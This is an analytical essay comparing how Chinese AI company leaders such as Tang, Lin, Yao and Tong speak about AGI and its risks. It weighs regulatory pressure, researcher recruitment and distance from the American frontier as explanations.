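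The startups are not insulated from the state either. Zhipu, which is listed in Hong Kong, concentrates on state customers, according to ChinaTalk. The introduction to DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford discussion of Xi Jinping's speech at the World AI Conference in July, lists Moonshot's "seemingly coordinated" release of Kimi K3 among the events to be discussed. Naming loss of control as a risk probably does not offend officials in Beijing, because the internet regulator has named it since 2024, and it may even help a company sell to government offices. Chan observed in *Does China care about AGI?* that Chinese technology leaders talk openly about AGI, while policymakers seem much less interested in a race to reach it. Executives who promise AGI are therefore not repeating an official line, but they do not seem to get into trouble for it.

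Fear of regulators helps explain why the incumbents prefer principles and reports to improvised answers. It may also help explain the silence of ByteDance's leaders, who have to consider the US government as well as China's.

A better explanation is that the startups are led mostly by researchers and use AGI to recruit other researchers. Yang, Tang and Yan came from research. Liang came from finance, but he said in 2024 that the world's hardest problems attract the best people, and he hired many recent graduates to work on them. A company of 300 people cannot outbid ByteDance for long, so it has to offer something besides money, and AGI is the obvious choice.

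Dowson Tong and Yao Shunyu both work for Tencent, under the same regulators and at the same distance from the American frontier. Tong, who sells cloud services, played AGI down, while Yao, who came from OpenAI and has to hire researchers, made it the purpose of his organisation. ByteDance likewise started to write about general intelligence when it set up a programme for researchers who wanted freedom from half-yearly reviews. Talk of AGI therefore seems to depend more on the speaker's profession than on the type of company. The main exception is Eddie Wu, who promoted AGI and had a cloud business to sell.

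The explanation works less well for talk of danger. Chen, Lin, Tang and Yang are all researchers, and Yao has lately warned about bioweapons. But Gao, also a researcher, wanted AGI as quickly as possible, and Ma, who is not a researcher, saw "huge pain" coming. Researchers may also be asked about danger more often because they speak at events like AGI-Next, while analysts on earnings calls ask about margins.

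The last explanation is that companies behind the frontier see the danger as distant. This alone cannot explain why startups differ from incumbents, since all eight companies trail the best American developers, as many of their leaders say. Lin put the chance of a Chinese company leading the next new approach to AI at 20% at most, according to 世界新聞網's *中國AI四大巨頭 談中美AI競賽「中領先的機率不超過20%」*, and Tang told the same summit that the gap with the United States might be widening. Yet Lin and Yang both raised the dangers of advanced AI at that summit, so leaders who believe they are behind can still see those dangers.

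Distance from the frontier might still explain some of the variation among the eight companies. Baidu, which promised investors in August that it would regain the top tier, has said nothing about loss of control. Zhipu claimed that month to have matched Anthropic's Mythos at finding security flaws, and its founder, Tang, has since been more open about the risks of self-improvement than any other leader. In January, when he thought the gap might be growing, Tang talked about self-aware machines without any warning. He emphasized safety in the July letter, shortly after Zhipu released what it called its strongest open model. The timing fits this explanation, but the letter came a month before the Mythos claim, and the public debate had changed by the autumn, so he may have been responding to that.

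Alibaba is hard to reconcile with this view. Its Qwen models rank near the top in China and it has run a self-improvement experiment for more than a month, but its chief executive has still not named a danger of the kind Tang did. If Qwen's researchers are less free to speak than a founder, Lin might say more now that he has left.
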